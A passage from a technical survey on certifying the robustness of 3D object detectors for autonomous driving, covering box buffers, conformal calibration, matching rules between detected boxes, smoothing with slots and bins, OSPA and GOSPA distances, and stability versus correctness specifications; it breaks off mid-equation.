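The perturbation set also restricts the guarantee. It limits changes to the features, and the lemma doesn't show which movements of LiDAR points stay within that limit. This is hard to determine for PIXOR because its input stores the density of points in cells 10 cm wide, and a point that moves by a millimeter can cross into the next cell and change the density of both. A certificate for moved points would need bounds on the backbone, which is the larger part of the network.

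There is little evidence on whether robust training helps. With $\xi$ = 0.001 in the last three layers and a tolerance of 0.01, some models had a robust loss of zero before any robust training. Cheng concludes that the network already tolerates very small changes to its features, and suggests larger values of $\xi$ for training a more robust one, but the appendix gives no results for larger values. For now, the useful part of this work is its derivation of a buffer from a tolerance, which also applies to intervals from median smoothing or any other method.

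### Errors seen from the vehicle

A planner may not need the box to cover the whole car at a given moment. If the vehicle is driving toward the rear of the example car, only errors at the rear matter at that moment. *USC* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022), short for "uncompromising spatial constraints", requires only that the predicted box cover the object as seen from the vehicle.

Coverage can be checked in two views. In the view from the vehicle's camera, the outline of the predicted box must enclose the outline of the true box. A very large box far behind the object can also pass this test, so the boxes are compared from above as well. There, the nearest corner of the predicted box must be no farther from the vehicle than that of the true box, and the sides of the two boxes that face the vehicle must not cross.

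A score between 0 and 1 measures how nearly a box meets these constraints. The score is the share of the true outline that the predicted outline covers, multiplied by an average distance ratio that falls below 1 when the box's corners facing the vehicle are too far away. Suppose the rear of the example car is 18 m ahead and the camera is lower than the car's roof. A box 0.5 m too close scores 1 and one 0.5 m too far scores 0.92, although both have an IoU of 0.78. If the rear is only 5 m ahead, the box that is too far scores 0.75.

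Liao and colleagues tested whether such scores predict crashes. They simulated a car that parks itself while a pedestrian crosses its path, with 100 runs for each of 12 camera-based detectors. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for average precision, 0.81 for both the standard nuScenes score and their own score, and 0.93 for the average of those two. The combination looks promising, but 10 of the 12 detectors were retrained versions of a single model, so the ranking of the scores could easily change with other detectors.

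*Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (Deng, Qi and colleagues, 2021) measures errors in meters instead. It uses support distances, which are the shortest distances from an object to two lines through the vehicle, one along its direction of travel and one perpendicular to it. The error is the true distance minus the predicted one, so it is positive if the box extends past the object toward the line and negative if part of the object is uncovered. The paper's final measure drops the sign, but a containment specification has to keep it.

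They also show that IoU is a poor measure of how well boxes detect collisions. On the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of driving scenes, they checked for objects that overlapped an enlarged outline of the vehicle, first using the detector's boxes and then using the objects' real LiDAR points. The mean IoU of the boxes was 0.903 when both methods reported a collision and 0.904 when only one did. The mean support distance error, however, was 11 cm in the first case and 16 cm in the second.

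Part of that error comes from representing cars as boxes, because cars have rounded corners. Within 5 m of the vehicle, the mean error was 10.7 cm for the detector's boxes and 5.9 cm for the labeled boxes. A certificate that covers the true box therefore often reserves some space that the car doesn't occupy.

The view from the vehicle also changes as it moves. A box that covers only the rear half of the example car can meet the constraints of Liao and colleagues when seen from directly behind, but a vehicle that overtakes the car and pulls back in too early would hit the uncovered front. Deng and colleagues handle this by moving the predicted box with the object and recomputing the error at later times. For a certificate, it seems simpler to require full containment near the planned path and apply the weaker, one-sided requirement elsewhere.

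### Choosing the buffer from data

Cheng derives the buffer from a tolerance that someone has to choose and the network has to meet. Conformal prediction sets the buffer without a tolerance, using past errors measured on labeled examples. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Perceive With Confidence* on a four-legged robot that detects chairs with a pre-trained 3D detector and walks between them.

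Dixit and colleagues collect a calibration set of rooms, for example 400, compute the smallest buffer each room needs for the predicted boxes to cover all the true ones, and sort these buffers by size. If a new room comes from the same source as the others, the buffer it needs is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 401st among them. The 341st smallest of the 400 buffers is therefore large enough for the new room with a probability of at least 341/401, or 85%. They use a slightly larger buffer, so that the probability is at least 85% for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

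A larger buffer complicates this because it changes the robot's path, so the robot may see the chairs from angles that the calibration didn't include. Dixit and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the buffer to work from every position that the planner may use. This required a buffer of 0.73 m, compared with 0.02 m for an average over positions. Across 30 arrangements of real chairs in one room, the robot stayed safe in 90% of the trials with the larger buffer and hit a chair in half of the trials with the smaller one.

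With a buffer of 0.73 m on each side, the box around a half-meter-wide chair is almost 2 m wide. Eight such boxes would fill nearly half of the 8 m by 8 m test room. The robot can still get through because it treats a spot as occupied only if its boxes have covered that spot in every view so far, and the occupied space shrinks quickly as the robot walks. The method relies on the chairs staying still, so it would need changes to work in traffic.

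Work on 2D boxes shows how to avoid making boxes larger than necessary. *TriCCOT* (2026), a system for detecting objects in space, computes a separate correction for each edge, which can be negative if the detector usually places that edge too far out. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) divides the permitted error rate by four, so that the guarantee holds for all four edges at once. For a 3D box, each of the six faces would need a sixth of the permitted error rate.

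These guarantees are statistical, and an attacker can get around them. The 85% is an average over rooms that nobody tampered with, so it doesn't apply to a scan that someone has altered to make the detector fail. Even without altering a scan, an attacker could look for one of the 15% of rooms where the buffer is too small. Unlike Cheng's proof, however, the guarantee covers new scenes and real objects.

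### A huge box always covers

A huge box satisfies containment as easily as existence, and less extreme versions of this problem occur in practice. The table shows how the methods above enlarge a box for the example car in bird's-eye view. The last column gives the IoU between the enlarged box and the car, assuming the box contains the whole car.

| How the box is enlarged | Size | IoU with the car |
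|---|---|---|
| Buffer for the errors in the worked example | 4.8 × 2.9 m | 0.57 |
| Non-max-inclusion, largest increase reported | 5.2 × 3.2 m | 0.48 |
| Scaling for a guaranteed IoU of 0.8 | 6.0 × 3.0 m | 0.44 |
| Scaling for a guaranteed IoU of 0.7 | 7.4 × 3.7 m | 0.29 |

Only the first box would count as a correct detection at a threshold of 0.5. The extra width also causes practical problems. If the car drives in the middle of a 3.5 m wide lane and the planner keeps 0.5 m away from a 3.2 m wide box, the blocked space reaches 35 cm into the next lane. Deng and colleagues point out that a protruding box can make the vehicle brake suddenly, which is as dangerous as braking for a false alarm.

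An attacker could exploit non-max-inclusion to enlarge the output box. If boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 count as overlapping strongly, an attacker who creates a false 8 m long candidate containing the car's 4 m box can double the length of the output. The output still covers the car, so the containment proof doesn't protect against this attack.

The answer is to certify an upper limit on size together with containment. One way is to add a minimum IoU, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) does in a score that counts a box only if it overlaps the runway well and also covers it completely. Two detectors scored 0.77% and 1.31% before the conformal adjustment, because their boxes almost never covered the whole runway. However, a box that covers the car and has an IoU of 0.5 can still be 8 m long. A limit in meters is more useful to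 a planner:

$$b_{\text{true}} \;\subseteq\; b(x') \oplus \beta \;\subseteq\; b_{\text{true}} \oplus m.$$

With $m$ = 1 m, no face of the enlarged box may lie more than a meter outside the car.

Smoothing can provide both limits if the detector reports outer percentiles instead of medians. This follows from the percentile lemma of Chiang and colleagues, although their own detector reports medians. For the front face, the detector can report the 92.5th percentile of the face's position along the road over the noisy runs. If the largest allowed perturbation is 1.44 times the noise level, this value can't fall below the clean median or rise above the clean 99.8th percentile. For normally distributed positions with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the reported face is 0.14 m beyond the clean median without an attack and between 0 and 0.29 m beyond it under any allowed perturbation. The same method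 works for the rear and the sides.

The resulting box always covers the clean median box, and its size is bounded. Certifying the upper limit takes more computation, because estimating the 99.8th percentile at the same confidence as before requires about 5,800 runs instead of 2,000. The planner also has to add a buffer for the clean box's error, and conformal calibration on unperturbed scans could supply that buffer.

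## Matching the boxes found before and after a perturbation

So far, we have assumed that we know which box on the perturbed scan belongs to the example car. When a scene contains several cars, we need a rule for matching the boxes. Suppose the detector returns boxes at 10 m and 30 m on the clean scan and a single box at 30 m on a perturbed copy. If we pair the boxes by their order in the two lists, the near car's box appears to have moved by 20 m and the far car's box is missing. If we pair the closest boxes first, the far car's box hasn't moved and the near car's box is missing. All four guarantees depend on the matching rule, because each compares a box with its match.

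### Three rules of correspondence

Let $B$ be the list of clean boxes and $B'$ the list on a perturbed input $x'$. Write $b \sim b'$ if $b'$ is an acceptable version of $b$, for example because their IoU is at least 0.5 or because the parameters of $b'$ lie within the intervals for $b$. A certificate can then demand one of the following for every $x' \in S(x)$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no losses:} \quad & \text{every } b \in B \text{ has some } b' \in B' \text{ with } b \sim b' \\
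\text{no additions:} \quad & \text{every } b' \in B' \text{ has some } b \in B \text{ with } b \sim b' \\
\text{one-to-one:} \quad & \text{some bijection } \pi: B \to B' \text{ has } b \sim \pi(b) \text{ for every } b
\end{aligned}
$$

A bijection pairs every box in one list with exactly one box in the other. A detector that outputs boxes everywhere always satisfies the no-losses rule, and one that outputs nothing always satisfies the no-additions rule. Even when both rules apply, a detector can still merge two parked cars into one box if the tolerance is loose, or cover the whole scene with a huge box if the specification also requires only containment.

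An IoU threshold above 0.5 prevents such merging, as long as the clean boxes don't overlap each other. A box that has an IoU above 0.5 with a car has more than half of its own volume inside that car, and it can't have more than half of its volume inside each of two separate cars. (At exactly 0.5 it still can, because a box around two touching cars of the same size has an IoU of 0.5 with each.)

The opposite problem occurs when two perturbed boxes match one clean box. If both have an IoU above 0.7 with the clean box, their IoU with each other is above 0.4, by the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance. Non-maximum suppression at a threshold of 0.4 would delete one of them. So if the final list has been through this suppression and a match requires an IoU above 0.7, the no-losses and no-additions rules together imply a one-to-one pairing. If a match requires a lower IoU, the certificate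 has to include one-to-one pairing as an explicit condition.

Work on detection uses several of these rules. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) assigns each true box to its nearest prediction and lets several true boxes share one. It also mentions the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the smallest total distance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark with a no-losses rule for one object. The benchmark uses a reduced version of the image detector YOLOv2, which outputs five boxes for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 in total. At least one box must still predict the object with a high enough score, but it can be a different box for each perturbation. The property concerns the network's raw output, so a proof of it doesn't cover suppression.

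*VerifIoU* avoids matching boxes by assuming a single runway and checking only the highest-scoring box, and Huang and colleagues certify only the vehicle in front. This shortcut doesn't work on a street with several cars. If two cars have scores of 0.90 and 0.89, a perturbation that swaps the scores changes which car has the highest-scoring box, although the detector still finds both.

Scores can also affect a one-to-one pairing. *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?* (Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues, 2020) explains that average precision relies on a greedy assignment, which matches the highest-scoring prediction first. Suppose two parked cars have their centers at 0 and 2.5 m across the road, the perturbed boxes are at 1.3 and 3.5 m, and a match may be up to 1.5 m away. If the box at 1.3 m scores higher, it is matched to the car at 2.5 m, which is slightly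 closer, and no remaining car is within 1.5 m of the other box. If the box at 3.5 m scores higher, both boxes are matched. An optimal assignment matches both boxes in either case, so it is safer for a certificate.

### A fixed slot for every box

Chiang and colleagues convert each list of boxes into a vector with fixed slots instead of comparing the lists. They do this because median smoothing works on one number at a time, such as the distance of the box in slot 1. In each noisy run, they sort the boxes, write them into the slots in that order, and fill the remaining slots with infinity.

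Suppose one car is at 10 m and another at 30 m. The detector finds the far car at the same place in every noisy run but misses the near car in 20% of them. For a perturbation 1.44 times as large as the noise, the certified interval again extends from the 7.5th to the 92.5th percentile.

| Slot | Content in 80% of runs | Content in 20% of runs | Certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 1, sorted by distance | 10 m | 30 m | 10 to 30 m |
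| Slot 2, sorted by distance | 30 m | ∞ | 30 m to ∞ |
| Bin for 0–20 m | 10 m | ∞ | 10 m to ∞ |
| Bin for 20–40 m | 30 m | 30 m | exactly 30 m |

With sorting alone, the far car moves up to slot 1 whenever the detector misses the near one. The interval for slot 1 then stretches over 20 m, and slot 2 may be empty, so the far car has no useful certificate even though its box never changed. Separate bins for near and far boxes, each with its own slots, solve this. The near car correctly remains uncertified because the detector finds it in fewer than 92.5% of the runs.

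The problem gets worse on busier streets. If the far car has nine others in front of it and the detector misses each of them independently in 1% of the runs, at least one is missing in 8.6% of the runs, which is enough to make the far car's interval useless. False boxes cause the same problem. If the detector always finds both cars but also reports a false box at 5 m in 10% of the runs, the intervals become 5 to 10 m for slot 1 and 10 to 30 m for slot 2, and a third slot may contain a box.

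Chiang and colleagues bin boxes by class, so that a dog that appears only in some runs can't disturb the slots for cars, and by location, using a 3 by 3 grid over the image. Combining the two gives 720 bins for COCO's 80 object classes. On a street where most boxes are cars, binning by class separates very little, so a LiDAR detector would have to rely mainly on location.

Bins also cause a problem at their edges. A car at exactly 20 m, where the near bin meets the far bin, lands in each in about half of the noisy runs, so neither bin can certify it. Overlapping bins would help. If one covers 0 to 22 m and the next 18 to 40 m, a car near 20 m is always at least 2 m inside one of them. The detector may then report some cars twice and has to merge the duplicates in a later step.

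### A box that no run predicted

Median smoothing treats each coordinate separately, so a smoothed box can combine coordinates from different objects. Suppose one car is 10 m ahead and 3 m to the left, and another is 20 m ahead in the vehicle's own lane. The noise is heavy. In 45% of the runs the detector finds the near car, in 35% it finds only the far car, and in 20% it finds neither. Slot 1, sorted by distance, then contains:

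| Coordinate | Near car (45%) | Far car (35%) | Empty (20%) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 10 m | 20 m | ∞ | 20 m |
| Left | 3 m | 0 m | ∞ | 3 m |

The smoothed detector reports a car 20 m ahead and 3 m to the left, where no run detected one. Slot 2 is empty in more than half of the runs, so the detector outputs only this box and misses both real cars.

According to Chiang and colleagues, percentiles have the advantage of always returning a value the base detector can output, and of choosing between two distinct boxes instead of averaging them. This holds for each coordinate but not for the whole box. It holds approximately for the whole box when more than half of the runs put the same car into the slot, because the median of each coordinate then lies within the range of values for that car.

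A certified box also can't be a mixture like the one above if its forward and sideways intervals are both narrow. Each interval contains at least 85% of the clean runs, so at least 70% of the runs fall in both. But the same argument guarantees nothing for all seven parameters together, because seven times 15% is more than 100%.

Class labels have a similar problem, because Chiang and colleagues treat the label as one more coordinate. If person is class 1, bicycle is class 2 and car is class 3, and 40% of runs return person, 20% bicycle and 40% car, the median label is bicycle, even though it is the least common. Class bins remove this problem because every box in a bin has the same label.

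### How much the slots matter in practice

Chiang and colleagues tested their method on 5,000 COCO images with YOLOv3, which they didn't retrain, again with 2,000 noisy copies per image, $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.36. Slots also enter the score, because certified precision divides the certifiably correct boxes by the largest possible number of output boxes. (They describe this denominator as the number of "certifiably non-empty" slots, which would be the smallest possible number of boxes. The largest number includes every slot that a perturbation might fill. Their results fit this reading, because the number grows with the size of the perturbation.)

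The next table gives the average precision (AP) of the smoothed detector on unperturbed images, followed by the certified AP.

| Bins | Sorted by score | Sorted by location |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.60% / 1.24% | 21.51% / 1.24% |
| Class | 25.27% / 2.67% | 29.75% / 3.32% |
| Location | 27.48% / 3.23% | 28.90% / 2.67% |
| Class and location | 30.32% / 3.97% | 32.04% / 4.18% |

All eight combinations use the same detector, noise and percentile lemma. Improving only the slots raised AP from 17.60% to 32.04% and more than tripled the certified AP, so weak bounds for detectors are partly due to how the method matches boxes.

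Sorting by location usually helped, but within location bins it lowered the certified AP from 3.23% to 2.67%, probably because of low-scoring boxes. Sorting by score puts these boxes last, where they don't shift the others, while sorting by location can put them in the middle and shift every box behind them. Consistent with this, lowering the score threshold from 0.8 to 0.1, which lets in more low-scoring boxes, raised certified recall in location bins from 9.6% to 13.2% with sorting by score but reduced it from 9.7% to 8.8% with sorting by location.

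The denoiser in front of the detector mattered even more than the bins. Without it, the best combination dropped to an AP of 9.49% and a certified AP of 0.44%. Two other detectors, Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but reached certified APs of only 1.67% and 1.54%. Chiang and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it.

Some of the drop in AP from 48.66% for unsmoothed YOLOv3 to 32.04% for the smoothed detector may come from how AP was calculated. The 32.04% is the area under a precision-recall curve with only five score thresholds. At the lowest threshold, the smoothed detector finds just 37.9% of the real objects, so the area can't exceed 37.9%. If the 48.66% comes from a full curve that includes boxes with lower scores, the two numbers aren't quite comparable.

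The certified AP of about 4.2% also makes the results for the boxes the detector does find look worse than they are. At a score threshold of 0.8, the smoothed detector correctly finds 20.9% of the real objects, and more than half of these (11.4% of all objects) have a certificate. Precision falls much more, from 91.9% to a certified 29.7%. The certified AP is low because it combines precision and recall, which are both low.

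In a smaller test on 500 images, the certified values fell as the allowed perturbation grew:

| Perturbation norm | Certified recall | Certified precision | Largest possible number of boxes, relative to no perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary values) | 16.1% | 89.3% | 1.0 |
| 0.10 | 13.5% | 63.1% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 10.8% | 41.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.36 | 9.1% | 28.9% | 1.8 |
| 0.50 | 6.8% | 15.8% | 2.4 |

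The last column is recall divided by precision, which gives the number of boxes per real object. At a norm of 0.50, the certificate has to allow for more than twice as many boxes as the detector normally outputs.

Slots make a missing near car look like a far car that moved, which may also help explain why the certificate is so much weaker than the result under attack, where recall fell by only 1.1%. But the attack, DAG, targets the classification stage of detectors and estimated its direction from only five noisy samples, so it was not a very demanding test. Chiang and colleagues also report only its effect on recall, while most of the certified loss is in precision, so the experiment does not show how many extra boxes an attacker could create.

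### Certifying the best match

One way to avoid slots is to ask how well the best box in the list matches a particular clean box $b$:

$$s_b(x') = \max_{b' \in D(x')} \mathrm{IoU}(b', b).$$

The maximum doesn't depend on the order of the boxes. It is a single number, so the percentile lemma applies to it directly. In the example with cars at 10 m and 30 m, suppose the far car's best match has an IoU of at least 0.9 in every noisy run. Then, without using bins, the certificate guarantees a median IoU of at least 0.9 under any allowed perturbation, whatever happens to the near car.

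The same statistic is useful for testing without proofs. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) computes each true object's highest IoU with any predicted box of the right class, or zero if there is no such box, and searches for small perturbations that lower this value. For this purpose it doesn't matter which box has the highest IoU.

A certified best match guarantees that at least half of the noisy runs on the perturbed scan contain some box close to $b$. It doesn't identify that box, and the detector can't search for it because $b$ comes from the clean scan. The statistic also doesn't penalize extra boxes, since adding a box can raise the maximum but never lower it. The certificate therefore applies to the noisy runs rather than to the output that a planner receives.

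The guarantee can apply to the output if a fixed set of template boxes replaces the clean box. The smoothed detector reports a template whenever at least half of the noisy runs contain a box that has an IoU of at least 0.8 with it. If more than 92.5% of the noisy runs on the unperturbed input contain such a box for some template, the detector provably still reports that template after the perturbation. The reported box doesn't move, so its IoU with the clean box stays the same.

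This method needs a very fine grid of templates. To guarantee that some template of the right size and heading has an IoU of at least 0.9 with the example car's box, the templates must be about 14 cm apart along the car's length, 7 cm apart across its width and 5 cm apart vertically. An area of 80 m by 40 m then has more than 300,000 horizontal positions alone. The detector only needs to check templates near boxes from its noisy runs, but it still has to merge neighboring templates that describe the same car.

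### Distances between whole lists

Researchers who track several objects at once have long needed a single number for the difference between two lists. OSPA, short for optimal sub-pattern assignment, pairs the boxes as well as possible and charges for the ones left over. With $1-\mathrm{IoU}$ as the distance between boxes, and with $m$ boxes in the shorter list and $n$ in the longer one, it is

$$\mathrm{OSPA} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(1-\mathrm{IoU}(b_i, b'_{\pi(i)})\bigr) + (n-m)\right),$$

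where $\pi$ runs over all ways to give each box in the shorter list its own partner. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Planning for Jointly Discovering and Tracking Mobile Object* (2019), which credits the metric to Schuhmacher, Vo and Vo, splits it into a part for misplaced objects and a part for the difference in number.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend distances such as OSPA for judging detectors because they need no IoU threshold. In one of their examples, one detector finds four of five people with an IoU of 0.8 each, and a second finds one person perfectly and misses the rest. Counting matches ranks the first detector higher at any threshold up to 0.8 and the second higher at any threshold above that. OSPA gives the first detector an error of 0.36 and the second an error of 0.8.

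They also simulated predictions whose correct ranking they knew. OSPA put about 3.1% of the pairs in the wrong order, and the Hausdorff distance 7.8%. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any box in either list to the nearest box in the other, so a limit on it amounts to both the no-losses and no-additions rules.

A threshold also violates the triangle inequality. If we shift the example car's box forward by 1.2 m and then by another 1.2 m, each step has an IoU of 0.54 and counts as a match at a threshold of 0.5. But the first and last boxes have an IoU of only 0.25, so they don't match. Center smoothing relies on the triangle inequality, so it can't certify a count of matched boxes in the way it certifies OSPA.

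Dividing by the number of boxes makes OSPA hard to use as a safety limit. Losing one car out of two gives 0.5, but losing one out of ten gives only 0.1, the same as ten boxes that each have an IoU of 0.9. In *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016) also criticize OSPA because, when there are no real objects, it gives the same error for one false object as for ten.

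Simply dropping the division isn't enough. In their simulation with two real objects and three false ones, missing both real objects lowered the undivided OSPA from 28.5 to 24.0, because a missing object could no longer add a localization error. Their alternative, GOSPA, charges separately for every unpaired box. In its simplest form, it is

$$\mathrm{GOSPA} = \min_{\gamma}\left(\sum_{(i,j)\in\gamma}\bigl(1-\mathrm{IoU}(b_i,b'_j)\bigr) + \frac{c}{2}\,(\text{lost boxes} + \text{added boxes})\right),$$

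where $\gamma$ is a set of pairs that uses each box at most once, and $c$ is the largest distance at which pairing two boxes is worthwhile. In the same simulation, GOSPA rose from 16.5 to 20.

Nguyen and colleagues defend the division because without it, three boxes with an IoU of 0.75 each (a total error of 0.75) score worse than a single box with an IoU of 0.3 (an error of 0.7). This argument is good for ranking detectors on different scenes, but a certificate compares two outputs for the same scene. In GOSPA with $c = 1$, every lost or added box increases the error by 0.5, so a certified value below 0.5 rules out both. The pairing is then one-to-one, and every pair has an IoU above 0.5.

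Researchers already use GOSPA to compare detectors. *TGOSPA Metric Parameters Selection and Evaluation for Visual Multi-object Tracking* (2024) used a version of GOSPA for tracks to compare three pedestrian detectors. Its settings treated boxes with an IoU below 0.745 as false. Missed and false boxes accounted for most of the error, and the detector based on Faster R-CNN did best.

GOSPA is harder to certify. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the center smoothing of Kumar and Goldstein covers it in principle. The practical algorithm returns the complete output of one noisy run, so it never mixes coordinates from different cars. But the certified bound includes a factor of 3, so a value below 0.5 requires nearly all runs to be within a distance of 1/6 from the returned list. For ten cars, this allows an average of only 0.017 per car, or a forward error of 3.4 cm each.

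A single unreliable car can also spoil the guarantee for the whole street. If the detector misses one car in 10% of the runs and is otherwise perfect, the radius is 0.5 and the certified GOSPA is 1.5. The certificate then allows a total of three lost or added boxes, and doesn't show which cars they might affect. Location bins would have confined the problem to one part of the scene. (GOSPA does avoid a related flaw of OSPA that *Probabilistic GOSPA* (2024) calls the "spooky effect", in which the likely presence of one object changes the best estimate for unrelated objects far away.)

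GOSPA also penalizes a false box as much as a lost one. *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms* (2025) lets the two penalties differ. This suits driving better, but the distance between two lists of boxes then depends on which list comes first. Kumar and Goldstein suggest taking the sum or the maximum of the distances in both directions, but here that would make the two penalties equal again. It is simpler to certify separate limits on lost and added boxes.

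### Rules that work without the clean scan

A certificate is computed from the clean scan, so it can refer to the clean output. The deployed detector has only the scan it receives, which may already be perturbed. It can sort boxes by score or location, put them into fixed bins, choose the highest-scoring box, check fixed grid points or templates, and compare its own noisy runs. Without the clean output, it can't give each box the number of the nearest clean box, search for the best match to a clean box, or compute an optimal assignment to the clean list.

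The proof fails if we run the base detector once on the received scan without noise, create a slot for each box it finds, and match the boxes from the noisy runs to these slots. This method would avoid most of the trouble with sorting and bins, but the percentile lemma requires the same function on the clean and the perturbed scan, and the slots change with the perturbation. An attacker who makes the base detector miss a car in the noise-free run removes the car's slot, even if every noisy run still finds the car.

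Boxes from earlier scans are a better source of slots. A tracker can predict where each known car should be before the next scan arrives, and the detector can match the boxes from every noisy run to these predictions. Since the predictions don't depend on the new scan, the function stays the same under any perturbation of that scan, and the lemma applies. Cars that have just come into view still need fixed bins. The certificate also holds only for the given tracker predictions, so if an attacker can perturb several scans in a row, the proof has to cover the whole sequence.

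## Whether to compare with the clean prediction or the true box

A matching rule settles which boxes to compare, but the certificate also needs a reference. One option is the clean box $b(x)$, which the detector itself predicts on the unperturbed scan. The other is the true box. For overlap, the two specifications are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{stability:} \quad & \mathrm{IoU}(b(x'), b(x)) \ge a \\
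\text{correctness:} \quad & \mathrm{IoU}(b(x'), b_{\text{true}}) \ge t
\end{aligned}
$$

for every $x' \in S(x)$.

Checking stability requires no labels, so a vehicle can do it on new scans. But a detector can be stable and still wrong. For example, a detector that reports a car 20 m ahead whatever the scan contains is perfectly stable under any perturbation. If a detector misses a car in the clean scan, there is no clean box to compare with, so a stability certificate doesn't protect that car. If the certificate also rules out added boxes, it guarantees that the detector will keep missing the car under every perturbation it covers.

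Stable mistakes are common, at least among classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* reports that randomized smoothing certified 70.1% of ImageNet photographs against perturbations of norm 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly labeled. One in five certified photographs therefore had a wrong label that provably stays the same under those perturbations.

Comparing with the true box rules this out, but it requires labels from a human or a simulator, and cars on the road have none. It also mixes accuracy with robustness, because a failed certificate doesn't show whether the detector was fragile or just inaccurate, like the runway network of Elboher and colleagues. It therefore helps to report the results of both comparisons.

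Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing uses the clean prediction as its reference. Cohen et al. call their property "stability" but measure it against the true box, as do Elboher et al. and Brückner et al. Huang et al. take the true box from a simulator, and Xiang et al.'s patch defenses and Cheng's training method also rely on labels. Chiang et al. use the true box for their certified precision and recall, but their coordinate intervals don't involve a reference box. An engineer can compute these intervals on an unlabeled scan and compare them with the true box once it is labeled.

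### From stability to correctness

The Jaccard distance, 1 − IoU, obeys the triangle inequality, which links the two specifications. Suppose the perturbed box has an IoU of at least $a$ with the clean box, and the clean box has an IoU of $b$ with the true box. Then

$$1 - \mathrm{IoU}(b(x'), b_{\text{true}}) \le (1-a) + (1-b),$$

and so the IoU with the true box is at least $a + b - 1$. If both values are 0.8, the guarantee is 0.6.

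No better rule is possible from these two numbers alone. Suppose the clean box is 5 m long, the example car fills the rear 4 m of that box, and the perturbed box fills the front 4 m. The car and the perturbed box each have an IoU of 0.8 with the clean box. They share 3 m and together cover 5 m, so their IoU is exactly 0.6.

The rule guarantees nothing when $a + b$ is 1 or less. If both are 0.5, the car can fill the rear half of an 8 m clean box while the perturbed box fills the front half, so the perturbed box doesn't overlap the car. The table shows how stable a box has to be for the rule to give a useful result.

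| IoU of the clean box with the true box | IoU with the clean box needed to guarantee 0.5 | Needed to guarantee 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | impossible |

These requirements are strict for center smoothing because of its factor of 3. The clean box here is the smoothed detector's, and developers may only know how accurate the base detector is. Kumar and Goldstein measure the distance between the two detectors' boxes separately and find it well below the certified distance. This distance adds a third term to the sum. If the base box has an IoU of 0.9 with the true box, the smoothed box 0.95 with the base box, and the perturbed box at least 0.8 with the smoothed box, then the perturbed box has an IoU of at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.65 with the true box.

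When a label is available, computing the worst overlap with the true box directly is better. If the clean box is 0.4 m too far forward and a perturbation can move it forward by another 0.4 m, the actual worst case is an error of 0.8 m and an IoU of 0.67, while the rule gives only 0.64. If the perturbation can only move the box backward, toward the car, the IoU never drops below its clean value of 0.82, but the rule still gives 0.64.

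For other guarantees, the link is simpler. Center errors add up in meters, so 0.3 m between the clean and true box and 0.4 m between the perturbed and clean box make at most 0.7 m. Containment carries over without any loss. If the perturbed box covers the clean box and the clean box covers the car, the perturbed box covers the car too. (With buffers and matching headings, the buffers add up.)

Nobody knows $b$ on a new scan, but it can be estimated from a labeled test set. Suppose the smoothed detector's clean boxes reach an IoU of at least 0.8 with the true boxes for 90% of the cars in the set, counting missed cars as zero. Then for about 90% of cars in similar scenes, a certified stability of 0.8 implies an IoU of at least 0.6 with the true box. But the share of cars whose clean boxes fall below 0.8 can be higher among certified cars. If the certificate succeeds for only half of all cars,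 and that half includes the entire 10% below 0.8, the share is 20%.

### When the received scan is already perturbed

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* handles inputs that an attacker has already changed, though only for classifiers. It reverses the perturbation set, so the certificate covers every input from which an attacker could have produced the received one.

If the attacker moves points within an $\ell_2$ limit, the clean scans that could have produced the received scan form a ball of the same size around it. The percentile lemma therefore also works in reverse, so percentiles from the received scan bound the box that the smoothed detector would have given on the unseen clean scan. If the attacker can only add points, the clean scan has fewer points than the received one, so the certificate must cover deletions rather than additions.

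### When the car itself moves

Cohen and colleagues assume that perturbations leave the true box in place, but the true box moves when the car itself turns or drives away. If the example car turns by 20° about its center, the correct box turns with it and has an IoU of 0.71 with the clean box. A stability threshold of 0.7 accepts this box, but it also accepts a box that doesn't turn at all and one that turns 20° the wrong way, which has an IoU of only 0.55 with the turned car. Shifts are worse because the test rejects the correct box once the car has moved forward by more than 0.71 m, but still accepts a box that stays in the original position.

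A specification for moving objects needs the distinction between invariance and equivariance. Let $g$ be a motion, and write $g \cdot x$ for the scan after the motion and $g \cdot D(x)$ for the clean boxes moved in the same way. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{invariance:} \quad & D(g \cdot x) = D(x) \\
\text{equivariance:} \quad & D(g \cdot x) = g \cdot D(x).
\end{aligned}
$$

*Transformation-Equivariant 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2022) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which the motion has no effect on the output. A correct box has both properties. Yu, Wu and Yi (2022) point out in *Rotationally Equivariant 3D Object Detection* that when a car turns, its box should change heading but not size. The class should also stay the same.

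Let $x_\alpha$ be the scan after the car has turned by $\alpha$ about its own center, and $x_t$ the scan after it has moved forward by $t$. With a tolerance, invariance would require $\mathrm{IoU}(b(x_\alpha), b(x)) \ge a$ and $\mathrm{IoU}(b(x_t), b(x)) \ge a$, which are the wrong requirements here. The equivariant versions are

$$
\begin{aligned}
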